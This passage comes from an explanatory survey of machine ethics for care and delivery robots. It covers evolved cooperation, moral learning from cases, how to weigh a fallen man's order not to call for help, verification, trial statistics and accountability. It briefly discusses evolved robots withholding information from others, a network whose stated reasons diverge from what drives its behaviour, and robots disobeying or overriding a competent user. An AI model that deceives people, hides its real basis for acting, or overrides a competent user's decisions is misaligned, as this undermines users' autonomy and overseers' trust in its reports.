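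The working definition of an artificial conscience requires a standard other than the task, but it doesn't require feelings. Pereira's guilty players come fairly close to meeting it, since they keep a record of their own wrongs and change their behavior because of it. The food-sharing robots barely qualify, because one of their network's outputs determines whether they keep food or give it away, but nothing in the network compares that choice with a standard.

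Evolved restraint can hold within a robot's lifetime even when the robot would gain by breaking it. The weights are fixed, so a robot from a group of clones would probably go on sharing if somebody moved it among strangers, even though it would lose by sharing every time. Over generations among strangers, though, its descendants would stop sharing. André and Nolfi started ten populations with robots that always helped and paired them with unrelated partners. Helping quickly declined because the helpers gave up food and got nothing back.

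Evolved restraint therefore protects those whose fate affects the fitness of the robot's weights. In the experiments, these were clones and partners who could return a favour. Where robots were neither, as with those that stopped lighting up at the food, selection favoured keeping information from others. The guilt models include this limit as a requirement. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, Pereira writes that guilt-prone agents should not feel guilty towards agents without guilt, who would abuse them. This is sound advice for a population of traders, but a confused patient may hit the robot washing her and show no remorse, and a robot with this kind of guilt would then have no reason to be gentle.

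People could make a robot's fitness depend on how it treats them. Owners who return rough robots and reorder gentle ones are selecting for gentleness, much as breeders did with dogs. But they can select only against harm they notice. A patient who doesn't know that her robot crushes her tablets into her yoghurt won't complain, and the family that pays for the robot may be very pleased with it.

Hall's 2000 essay puts some hope in trade, arguing that moral codes tend to expand to include outsiders because larger groups gain security and more trading partners. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a later book, adds the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. If you make widgets and give Joe twelve of them for the eight doohickeys he makes in a day, you both gain, even though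 you are faster at making both. Hall infers that even much more productive machines will gain by trading with us. But the law doesn't make robbery any less profitable, and it offers little to people who have nothing to sell. Hall also concedes in the chapter that AIs may differ in ability much more than people do, which could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours.

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, the philosopher Eric Dietrich draws the opposite lesson from evolution. He argues that selection gave people a strong preference for their own kin and group, which brings cruelty to outsiders, and that machines without such a past could be morally better than we are. He also argues that once we have built them we should let ourselves die out, though few readers will think this follows. If he is right about the source of this cruelty, evolving robots in rival groups would bring back the favouritism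 that engineers could otherwise leave out. Hall could accept this, since he too wants people to build the conscience. In the later chapter he suggests that AIs can start out nice and learn selfishness only if they need it.

### Teaching a network from moral cases

A conscience could also come from examples. In Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?*, the philosopher Don Howard contrasts top-down approaches, in which people program in moral rules, with bottom-up ones, in which a machine learns from experience. He defends the bottom-up approach with virtue ethics, which treats good character as a set of habits acquired through a lifetime of practice. No programmer can write a rule for every contingency, and people mostly don't act by consulting rules.

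In 2016 Howard and Ioan Muntean proposed a way to do this, in *A Minimalist Model of the Artificial Autonomous Moral Agent*. They start from moral data, which describe how people typically behave, and evolve neural networks that classify actions as right, wrong or neutral. Each network receives a case as a list of numbers, which might encode who is affected, what they agreed to and what will happen to them. Networks whose verdicts agree better with human verdicts produce more offspring. The best network should then classify new cases consistently with the cases used to evolve it.

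This avoids the main weakness of evolved cooperation. A network's fitness depends only on how well it agrees with human judgement, so it gains nothing by favouring its clones, and a patient who can't return a favour is given as much weight as people said she should have. Howard and Muntean offered a model and argued for the method, but they did not test such a network in control of a robot. Their proposal turns moral learning into a problem that evolutionary search can work on, and leaves open how well the search would do on hard cases.

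There are reasons to doubt that a network could evolve or learn a conscience. If patients in the training cases always shouted when somebody forced treatment on them, a network could score perfectly by detecting shouting. It would then approve of treating patients against their will if they didn't shout, as in the yoghurt case. A network evolved on the verdicts of Huckleberry Finn's neighbours would condemn him for helping Jim. A robot could also classify an act as wrong and still do it. Large models trained on human writing have learned a great deal about what people approve of, but in the tests of robot constitutions, adding one prompt made a model without a constitution disagree with people most of the time.

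Critics of bottom-up methods also object that nobody can see inside the resulting network or predict its verdicts. Howard replies that the same is true of people, who act from habit and give reasons afterwards if asked. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a full derivation of every act. But it is a weaker reason to trust the network, because we have long experience of how people go wrong, and one person's bad habits can't be quickly copied to thousands of others the way a flawed network can.

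### Would evolved norms be right?

Even if robots evolved stable norms that covered people, those norms might not be correct, only useful for spreading the controllers that followed them. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) raises this problem for human morality and uses it to argue against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them.

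Street begins by claiming that natural selection has strongly shaped what people value. For instance, we care more for our own children than for strangers, and ancestors who did so left more descendants. Charles Darwin imagined that if people were reared like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Street then asks moral realists how selection is related to the independent moral truth. If there is no relation, it would be an enormous coincidence for our values to have ended up near the truth. She compares it to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. But a simpler biological explanation is that caring for children leads to more surviving children, whether or not it is also good.

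In an influential realist reply, David Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures towards valuing whatever helps them survive, so on this assumption it also pushes their values roughly towards the truth. The match is then no coincidence, even though selection never responds to the truth itself. Street answers that anyone who replies this way assumes a moral claim, that survival is good, when she has questioned whether we are entitled to such claims. Enoch's defenders can say that we cannot assess any of our beliefs without relying on some of them.

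Even if Enoch's reply succeeds for people, it doesn't automatically carry over to robots. It works only if what selection promotes is good. Selection promoted pushing food against a white wall in Waibel's robots, and in a delivery fleet it would promote deliveries or sales. Nobody thinks those are good in the way that human survival may be. A realist should therefore expect evolved robot norms to be right only as far as the selection score happens to follow what is really valuable, and has to find out whether it does by some means other than the norms' success.

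Street's own answer is constructivist, meaning that moral truths aren't independent of us. What a person has reason to do is whatever follows from her own values once she has thought them through, which explains why her values and the truth are connected. A controller with 33 weights has no values to think through, so its norms would be neither true nor false for it. A future robot that did value things is a harder case. If everything it valued supported leaving strangers stuck, then on Street's view it might have no reason to help them. We could oppose it on the basis of our own values, but we couldn't say it had made a mistake. Constructivists who follow Kant instead hold that any agent who acts for reasons is already committed to respecting other agents. This claim needs an argument about reasoning, which no evolutionary run could supply.

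Hall denies that there is an absolute right and wrong, yet he says that some moral codes are better than others because they make the societies that hold them prosper. His signs of prosperity include population and military power, so a society of machines that spread by driving people off their land could qualify as very prosperous.

When an engineer breeds robots, selection does respond to moral judgement, because the engineer's judgement sets the score. André and Nolfi got their reciprocator by rewarding the behaviour they wanted, and Howard and Muntean would reward agreement with human verdicts. Street would add that the engineer's values evolved too. That is true, but a patient can argue with the engineer about what the robot ought to do and get the scoring changed before the next generation.

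## Which ethics a robot should follow, and whether it must understand it

Whether an engineer programs, trains or evolves a robot, she has to decide what counts as good behaviour. Moral theories differ on this, and each requires the robot to represent different things. Some philosophers also think that no machine can be moral under any theory, because machines don't understand what they are doing.

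### Three ways to put ethics into a machine

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify ethical machines using a 2005 scheme by Allen, Smit and Wallach, which adds hybrid approaches to the top-down and bottom-up ones that Howard contrasted. In a top-down machine, such as Arkin's governor, people write the rules in advance. Such a machine is predictable, but translating a theory or a professional code into a program can lose some of its meaning. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, cite an estimate that a driverless car would need nearly 200 rules, ordered in several ways, to fit local expectations.

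Nobody has to state an ethical theory for a bottom-up machine, such as the evolved networks that Howard and Muntean proposed, but the machine may learn the wrong rule from the cases it is given.

Hybrid approaches combine top-down rules with bottom-up learning. The Andersons start from prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. They explain in Poulsen and colleagues that a learned principle should decide between duties that conflict. A robot constitution is also a hybrid in practice, since people write the sentences but a trained model interprets them. Most of the 48 machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed were top-down, and slightly under a quarter were hybrid.

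The choice between hand-coding a robot's ethics and training them doesn't determine which ethical theory the robot follows. An engineer can write a calculation of consequences by hand, or train a network to predict which duties people consider binding.

### A fall, and an order not to call for help

In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe Louis, an imaginary older man who doesn't want his care robot to alert anyone when he falls. Suppose he falls about once a week and usually gets up by himself, but tonight he has been on the kitchen floor for several minutes and hasn't withdrawn his order.

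A duty-based theory judges an act by whether it follows certain rules or respects certain rights. Here, the plausible duties to respect the owner's decisions and to get help for an injured person conflict. If the programmer ranks obedience first, Louis could lie there all night, but if she ranks safety first, his order will never count. She could write exceptions, such as calling for help after ten minutes, but then she would need another for when he lies down to fix the sink.

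*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) treats every decision as conditional on the reasons behind it. Someone who steps into the road without seeing a car has decided to cross if no car is coming, so pulling her back doesn't violate her autonomy. Louis may likewise have meant "don't call if I can get up by myself", because he hates fuss, or he may have meant "don't call even if I can't get up". Calling when he is stuck respects the first decision but overrides the second. A duty-based robot therefore has to represent the reasons and conditions attached to an order, and whether Louis was competent to give it. The simplest way to find out is to ask him when he gives the order.

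A consequentialist theory judges acts by their results, so the robot needs probabilities and a common scale for different harms. Suppose Louis gets up by himself after 95 of every 100 falls and is stuck after the other 5. Of the 95 falls, he is still on the floor after two minutes in half, after five minutes in 10 per cent, and after ten minutes in 2 per cent. Suppose also that leaving him when he is stuck does 40 units of harm, however long he has already waited, and that calling against his order does 10.

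| Time on the floor | Chance that he is stuck | Expected harm of not calling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 5% | 2.0 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | 3.8 |
| 5 minutes | 34% | 13.8 |
| 10 minutes | 72% | 29.0 |

After five minutes, Louis would still be on the floor in 9.5 of the 95 falls and in all 5 of the others, so those 5 make up 34 per cent of the remaining cases. The robot should therefore wait at two minutes and call by five. If overriding Louis does 20 units of harm instead of 10, it should wait until some time between five and ten minutes. If it does 50, the robot should never call. Designers could estimate the probabilities from records of his falls, but they could not get the harm values from any record.

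In virtue ethics, the right action is what a person of good character would do. A good carer would probably crouch down and talk to Louis, offer him an arm, and notice whether he sounded embarrassed or frightened. To imitate her, the robot must represent these details and have some record of how good carers respond to them. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, replying to Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, argued that no rules determine how small differences between situations change what is appropriate. He compared this to negligence, which juries recognise case by case without general criteria.

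### A robot with an adjustable character

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no machine based purely on virtue ethics. Ramanayake and Nallur have since built a hybrid system inspired by it for a simulated robot that reminds a resident to take his medicine. The resident keeps acknowledging the reminder without taking the medicine. The robot's rules require it to alert a care worker, but it can instead remind him again or record the missed dose.

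The robot may break a rule only if stored expert opinions support the exception and the exception suits the robot's character. For the first condition, the program looks up the three most similar cases in a collection assessed by a care practitioner with over ten years' experience. The robot's character is three numbers, which represent its regard for autonomy, regard for wellbeing and willingness to take risks. If its regard for autonomy is 8 out of 10, an exception made for the sake of autonomy must have an autonomy score of at least 0.2. If its regard is 3, the score must be at least 0.7. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5, so only the robot with the higher regard for autonomy could choose it, and only if the risk was also within that robot's limit.

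Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters for a robot that reminds a resident to take his medicine, testing each in six cases. When the medicine was a painkiller and the resident had missed no earlier doses, a robot that valued autonomy and tolerated risk reminded him twice more and then recorded the dose. One that valued wellbeing alerted the care worker after he had twice acknowledged a reminder without taking the medicine. A cautious robot that valued autonomy just kept reminding him. With insulin, where a missed dose can be fatal, all four alerted the care worker the first time he acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the medicine.

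Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. Ramanayake and Nallur had asked them to take account of each robot's character, its rules and the expert opinion. One ethicist marked down two robots for not favouring autonomy as strongly as their characters implied, even though both had followed the expert. The ratings therefore partly measure how well a robot's behaviour matched its character, and they can't establish which character Louis's robot should have.

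Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, doubt that engineers can add virtue as a separate module, because for Aristotle virtue lies in using all one's abilities well. They would build a machine that can form habits, then let it learn from people's reactions, from reviewing its own acts and from watching moral exemplars. This approach suits learned controllers better than a table of thresholds, but it makes the ethical constraint harder to inspect or protect from later training.

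### Disagreement about Louis

The three approaches can easily agree that the robot should speak to Louis first, and will usually agree that it should call if he doesn't answer. They are most likely to disagree if he is clear-headed, can't get up and still says no.

Draper and colleagues held nine discussion groups with 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants generally gave great weight to the wishes of the person living with the robot, and they sympathised with Louis for wanting to try to get up alone. But they were uncomfortable with letting him program the robot never to call, even when he was stuck, and they did not agree on when it should step in.

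Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, argues that home robots for competent older adults should never act paternalistically, which seems to mean the robot should leave the decision to Louis. By contrast, *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) holds that an ethical service robot should "intelligently disobey" requests that would have undesirable results. It acknowledges that disobedience can conflict with respect for autonomy, and recommends that the robot suggest another solution where it can. For example, Louis might accept a call to a neighbour if he dreads worrying his family.

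Tolmeijer and colleagues find problems with deferring to the majority, to ethicists or to the law when choosing a robot's ethics. Majorities in many places once accepted slavery, ethicists are deeply divided on some questions, and the law does not cover most of everyday morality. They also point out that people agree about most ordinary situations, so disagreement affects fewer of a robot's decisions than philosophical debates might suggest.

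Some of Draper's participants assumed that the owner had accepted certain conditions along with the robot. An agreement made beforehand could let Louis choose how long the robot waits and whom it calls. Letting him choose would respect him more than using a setting chosen by the manufacturer, but somebody would still have to decide whether he may tell the robot never to call anyone.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

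The designers may also be unsure which moral view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness for cases where moral theories can be compared. To use it, the designers would assign each theory a probability of being correct. For each act, they would multiply each theory's probability by how good or bad the act is under that theory, and add the results. They would then choose the act with the highest total.

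Suppose a robot's designers give a 60 per cent probability to the view that the robot must obey a competent refusal, and 40 per cent to the view that safety comes first. On the first view, calling for help scores −10 and not calling scores 0. On the second, calling scores 0 and not calling scores −40. The expected value of calling is 0.6 × −10, or −6, and the expected value of not calling is 0.4 × −40, or −16. The robot should therefore call, although its designers think calling is probably wrong. Designers who use this method treat a moral mistake like any other risk, and accept a likely small wrong to avoid a less likely grave one.

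The main objection is that the two theories may have no common unit. The first view gives no basis for treating overriding Louis as a quarter as bad as leaving him is on the second view. Multiplying the first view's numbers by five doesn't change how it ranks the acts, but calling then scores −30, so the robot shouldn't call. One remedy is to rescale the theories so that the differences between options are equally large in each. With only two options, however, the more probable theory then always determines the choice, regardless of how much is at stake.

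This objection is serious, but ignoring the uncertainty doesn't avoid the problem. A designer who programs only the theory she finds most likely has also decided that the other one counts for nothing. It seems better to write the numbers down, test how much the robot's behaviour depends on them, and ask Louis when it does.

### Whether a machine can be a moral agent

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that a machine can be a moral agent even if it doesn't understand what it is doing. They define an agent by what it does when observed at a chosen level of detail. It must respond to its surroundings, change its state without being prompted, and be able to change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or harm. They compare such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which save lives although they experience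 the search as a game. On their view, an agent is accountable for an act if it is the source of the act, but responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. A robot that left someone lying on the floor could therefore be accountable without being to blame.

Under Kenneth Himma's stricter definition, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, a moral agent can make free choices, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in standard cases. He argues that these abilities require consciousness. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand what it means to cause them, and that only such a being can be a moral agent. Louis's robot does not know what a broken hip feels like, even if it classifies every groan correctly.

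Torrance, in *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics?*, distinguishes moral producers, which have duties, from moral consumers, which are owed duties. A chicken may be only a consumer, and a robot that feels nothing might be only a producer. Torrance leaves open whether such a robot could have real duties, but he thinks people would need a "paraethics" for robots either way, a set of expectations about how robots and people treat each other. These expectations would resemble professional guidelines, with different ones for medical care and policing. Manufacturers would have to build them in before mass production.

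Part of this dispute is about how to use the term "moral agent". Floridi, Sanders and Véliz can all agree that the robot feels nothing and that it can harm Louis. They disagree about whether causing harm in the right kind of way is enough to make it a moral agent.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise a more specific objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is mainly about autonomous weapons. They argue that we want an agent making grave decisions to do the right thing for the right reasons. Acting for a reason requires either beliefs and desires or the ability to see a fact as counting in favour of an act. In their view, machines have neither, so something is wrong with giving them such decisions, even if they always choose correctly.

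Their example is a racist who joins a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to a group he hates. He kills only the people a good soldier would kill, yet we would still find it troubling to send him. We would also find it troubling to send a sociopath, who hates nobody but doesn't care about anyone either.

One reply is that the robot isn't a bad agent because it isn't an agent at all. A sociopath ought to care and doesn't, but nobody expects a smoke alarm to care. The people who install the alarm can have good reasons. This reply works well for a hand-written rule that calls for help after ten minutes, but less well for an evolved controller, whose behaviour may not reflect its designers' reasons.

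The argument also doesn't establish how much acting for the right reasons matters compared with results, which is important where people would have no help without a robot.

Robert Sparrow's *Why Machines Cannot Be Moral* (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that machine ethicists misunderstand ethics. On this view, a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just a puzzle with the same solution for everyone in that position. A daughter deciding whether to respect her father's refusal can't hand the decision to an expert, because she will have to live with having made it. The force of moral advice also depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. We might listen to a widow about grief when the same words from a teenager would sound hollow. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks engineers could build at best a shallow imitation of ethics.

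He may well be right about dilemmas of this kind, which is a good reason not to use a robot as a moral adviser. But much of what people want from a care robot isn't advice. They need it to avoid trapping fingers, respect a refusal and telephone somebody when its owner is unconscious. A shallow imitation could do these things reliably, and Louis would benefit without regarding the robot as wise. Dancy similarly thinks a machine might select the right act without having the concept of appropriateness or feeling regret about the value it had to sacrifice.

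### Autonomous machines and moral standing

Hooker concludes that a truly autonomous machine must be ethical. He defines an action as behaviour that we can explain both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. We can explain a mosquito's bite only by its physical causes. But if a household robot left the dishes unwashed and explained that its joints were rusting and its mechanic had told it to avoid water, we might be able to explain its behaviour in both ways. The robot would not need feelings, only reasons coherent enough to explain what it did.

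He then argues that unethical reasons are never coherent. Reasons apply to anyone in the same position, so someone who lies for convenience must accept that everyone may do the same. But if everyone did, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. The liar's reasons therefore contradict themselves and can't explain the lie. On this account, the lie isn't an action, and a machine that always acted autonomously would never do wrong.

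Hooker's conclusion depends heavily on how autonomy is defined. If a robot steals from Louis, Hooker can say that it wasn't acting autonomously, but that doesn't prevent the theft. The argument gives no assurance about a particular robot until somebody checks that the robot's reasons are coherent and govern its behaviour. Hooker suggests training a network to produce reasons for its output and then testing those reasons ethically. But a network might learn to produce excellent reasons while something else in its weights determines what it does.

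Hooker also thinks that we would owe autonomous machines respect. If we chose to treat such a robot as an agent, it would be wrong to throw it away just because we wanted a new one, but we could repair it or stop it from damaging the furniture.

*Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) argues that whether robots become moral patients, meaning things to which others have moral obligations, is a choice rather than a discovery, because people make both the robots and the ethical systems that would include them. Bryson sees little benefit in building such robots and warns that their makers and operators could shift blame onto them. She concludes that we are obliged "not to build AI we are obliged to". She also argues that we needn't settle whether machines have experiences, because we can avoid giving them motives that involve suffering, such as fear of injury or longing for status.

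Evolution makes that choice harder to carry out. Bryson holds that people understand the principles of machine learning well enough to remain responsible for trained systems, even when they can't interpret the parts. But people can be responsible for a result without being able to control it. If damaged robots left fewer offspring, selection could favour a strong internal signal to avoid damage. Nobody would have chosen to include that signal, and it is unknown whether it could ever amount to fear.

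### What the engineer has to settle

How the disputes about content are settled affects what the robot does. In Louis's case, the amount of harm assigned to overriding him determined whether the robot called before five minutes, before ten or never. Someone has to make such decisions before deployment, and an engineer who relies on a default setting or a training set is still responsible for making them.

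Whether a robot needs an ethical constraint doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. A module that stops the arm before it hits Louis protects him whether or not the robot understands pain. Understanding would matter to the engineer if robots without it handled new cases worse. Véliz's argument gives a reason to suspect they do, since a carer who knows what pain is like may recognise it in forms that no training case contained. Engineers can investigate this by comparing the robot's decisions with those of good carers, without first deciding what consciousness is.

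The arguments of Purves and Sparrow bear more on which decisions to give a robot than on how to constrain it. A hospital that accepts them might let a robot call for help but require a person to decide whether to override a competent patient's refusal. The design would then need to give the robot a way to reach someone quickly and something safe to do while it waits.

Moral standing matters mainly for what people may do to the robot. Eiben and colleagues would have staff destroy new robots that fail screening. If Hooker is right, it would be wrong to destroy such a robot if it were autonomous and staff could repair it. Designers could follow Bryson and try to avoid building robots with moral standing, which would leave them free to use the kill switch.

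## Testing a changing controller, and who answers for it

Suppose the designers of Louis's robot have decided that it should call for help once he has been on the floor for five minutes. They still need reason to believe that it will, and that next month's version will too if the controller keeps changing. Before release, they can try to prove that the robot follows its rules, or run it and count what goes wrong. Neither method rules out an accident, so someone must also be able to find out what happened, and someone must be responsible for it.

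### What a proof covers

Formal verification is a mathematical check that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. For ethical modules, researchers mostly use model checking, in which software runs a program through every combination of inputs it could receive and looks for any that make it violate the requirement. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, describe it as a kind of exhaustive testing.

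In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) applied model checking to the consequence engine from Winfield's experiment with the hole. They rewrote the engine in a form the checker could handle and replaced its simulator with one that returned arbitrary predictions. The engine chose among four actions, each of which could have any combination of four results: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That gives 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 combinations across all four. The checker confirmed that the engine never chose an action predicted to put the human in the hole unless every other action was predicted to do the same.

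A second model in the same work gave a less reassuring result. A robot and two humans stood on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, and at each step each human had an even chance of moving towards the hole. Dennis and colleagues proved that a human never fell in if the robot believed she was in danger and that it had a safe path to her. One human never fell in, but the other did with a probability of 0.72, even though the engine followed its rules every time, because the robot's first move took it to a far corner and left the hole between them. The grid was much cruder than a real arena, so the figure does not estimate the risk with physical robots.

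The proof covers the module's choices, given its beliefs. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes the aim as showing that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, and leaves the real effects of those choices to a separate analysis. If the camera misses Louis behind the kitchen table, a module whose proof is flawless can still leave him there. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues point out that perceiving a risk to a person is hard even in controlled surroundings, and that the same fall is more dangerous for a frail person.

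In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose building the robot around this division. Several modules would each gather evidence about one matter, such as safety or privacy, and pass it to a central arbiter that applies the rules. Engineers could then prove properties of the arbiter and separately measure the accuracy of the evidence. The accuracy of the evidence has had much less attention. Most of the ethical machines they reviewed used very simple methods to establish the facts, or had the researchers supply them.

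Model checking also takes much longer as the number of options grows. Bremner and colleagues verified an extended version of the ethical layer from Vanderelst and Winfield's humanoid experiments. They wrote its rules as explicit logical statements, which software translated for the checker, reducing the risk of verifying a different program from the one on the robot. When the module had two options to compare, checking each of three properties based on Asimov's laws took under a minute. With three options, they gave up after a week. The checks succeeded only when they added the assumption that if the module ranked one option above a second, and the second above a third, it also ranked the first above the third. Even then, each property took 64 to 76 hours.

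Without that assumption, the checker soon found cases in which the module chose nothing. Bremner and colleagues accept that such assumptions are not guaranteed to hold, and suggest a monitor to detect when the robot's surroundings violate them. They also consider it sufficient to check this module with three options, although their robot compared five in its rescue experiments.

Such a proof is useful for a changing controller because it still holds after the change. The checker covered every input within its assumptions, so engineers can replace the controller with a mutated descendant without repeating the proof, as long as nobody alters the module. They do have to check again that the new controller carries out the actions the module selects.

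The rules may still be wrong. The principle in the Andersons' eldercare robot divides its choices into 13 regions. Dennis and Fisher note that engineers can make mistakes both in writing rules that reflect our values and in programming them. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, which would suit controllers that keep learning, but someone would still have to write the properties to verify.

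### What trials cover

Engineers mostly have to rely on trials to test the controller itself. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that it is hard to certify that a machine learning system meets any requirement, because it may solve a problem most of the time without anyone knowing whether it always will.

Suppose a delivery robot completes 3,000 independent trial trips without hurting anyone. If its true rate of harm were 1 in 1,000 trips, the chance of a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, n trials without harm support an upper limit of

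1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the limit at 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), researchers can usually run only about 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because people have to reset the scene by hand and large networks run slowly. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials needed a little. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a failure rate below 5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. A failure raises the number needed, so if the delivery robot hurts one person during its trials, it needs about 4,700 trips instead of 3,000 to support the same limit.

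A limit of 1 in 1,000 is not very reassuring either. A hundred robots making twenty trips a day each could hurt two people daily, and that rate would still be consistent with the test results. To support a limit of 1 in a million, a robot would need to complete three million trips without hurting anyone, which would take more than eleven years at two minutes a trip.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up or operator can make robot trials resemble one another. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) says that researchers who claim a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar objects should count the objects they tried, not the attempts. Likewise, if the 3,000 trips all took place around the same 30 patients, the engineers know a lot about those 30, but they can say only that the robot would probably hurt fewer than one in ten new patients.

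All this evidence applies only to the controller that was tested. Retraining or mutation produces a new one, and because a small change in the weights can change behaviour a great deal, testing has to start again from zero. At two minutes a trip, 3,000 trips take 100 hours, so a controller that changes every night will change before the test is finished. Showing only that the new version is no worse than the old one also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes about 356 trials of each controller.

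Evolution creates another problem if engineers use the trials to select which controllers survive. Among 1,000 candidates that each hurt someone on average once in 1,000 trips, about 50 will complete 3,000 trips without an accident by luck. A facility that screens new robots and releases those with clean records would release these 50, even though their records would be worthless as evidence. The engineers need fresh trials for the controller they have chosen, and they must not choose another whenever they dislike the result.

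Simulation can reduce the labour. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a method that pairs real trials with simulated ones and uses the difference in their results to correct the simulation. It saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the results agree closely, but none when they don't.

Counting injuries does not measure the quality of the robot's judgement, which researchers have tried to test by asking people. Allen and others proposed showing a judge pairs of actions, one by a human and one by a machine. The machine passes if the judge more often finds the human's action less moral. They saw that this might set the standard too low, since people often behave badly and we may tolerate less harm from machines. The Andersons instead asked five ethicists whether they would have made the same decisions as the machine. Winfield and colleagues report agreement of 75 to 100 per cent,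 depending on the subject. The most contested subject was whether a carer should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change her mind, as in the case of the woman with the heart tablets.

### The ethical black box

Some failures will therefore appear only after release. In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an ethical black box, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store the robot's sensor readings and a record of how its control system used them, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision.

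Bremner and colleagues built a version for their humanoid robots. Its time-stamped entries record the positions of the robots and objects, the actions the ethical layer considered, and each action's score on measures such as the human's distance from danger. They also record the layer's beliefs, the rule it applied and the action it selected. In one experiment, the log showed that the robot predicted its companion would walk into danger and compared five destinations. Two of these would keep the companion safe, and the robot chose the one that was less dangerous for itself.

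Suppose a hospital robot knocks down a visitor at a corner. If the log has no record of the visitor, perception failed. If it shows that the robot detected her but predicted that she would step aside, the model of human behaviour was wrong. If it shows that the module ranked punctual delivery above a small risk of contact, somebody wrote a bad rule. It might also show that the module ordered a stop but the brakes were too weak. These faults have different remedies, and often different people are to blame.

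The log is less helpful when the decision came from the network. Bremner and colleagues argue that records of sensor data and control processes aren't enough, because a person must be able to follow how the robot got from one to the other, and they consider this virtually impossible with neural networks. Investigators with a copy of the controller and its recorded inputs could still replay the accident with the visitor moved half a metre or her coat a different colour, and see whether the robot still hits her. They would need the exact version that was running that day. For networks with feedback connections, such as Khepera's, they would also need the internal signals from just before the accident, since the same sensor readings can produce different movements. Whoever runs an evolving fleet should therefore keep every released controller and a record of its parents.

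Access to the recorded data is a separate problem. Bremner and colleagues complain that makers of partly autonomous vehicles have let only their own experts see such data, and want outsiders to be able to examine it. This is right for accidents, but a recorder in Louis's home also records Louis, and he may reasonably object to a stranger looking through recordings of his evenings after something as minor as a dropped plate.

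### The responsibility gap

An investigation may establish what happened and find nobody who did anything wrong. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about its behaviour and could control it. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines can't, in principle, predict what those machines will do. It would then be unfair to blame them, and the machine isn't a suitable object of blame. His examples included neural networks and genetic programming, which evolves programs.

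Robert Sparrow, who also doubts that machines can be moral, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose its own targets, its commander did not choose this one, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that using the weapon would be wrong.

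Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller deny that this leaves a troubling gap. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare autonomous weapons with other engineered products. Nobody can build a bridge that will never collapse, so society sets a standard for how much risk it will tolerate. We can blame engineers for a collapse if they built below that standard, but if they met it, the deaths are a misfortune for which nobody deserves blame. On this view, the important question is whether the level of risk is fair to the people who bear it, and regulators have to answer that.

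This seems to me—

a bereaved daughter might reply—to let everybody off too easily. She would have a point wherever the standard is missing or nobody can check it. The bridge comparison needs a known rate of failure, and the trials of an evolved controller may support only a very loose limit, which lapses when the controller changes. But people who release such a robot know that they don't know its failure rate. If they release it anyway, we can blame them for that decision, even though they couldn't have predicted the particular accident. The gap is therefore narrower than Matthias thought. It remains where everyone took proper care and the robot did something that no reasonable test would have revealed.

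### Tracking and tracing

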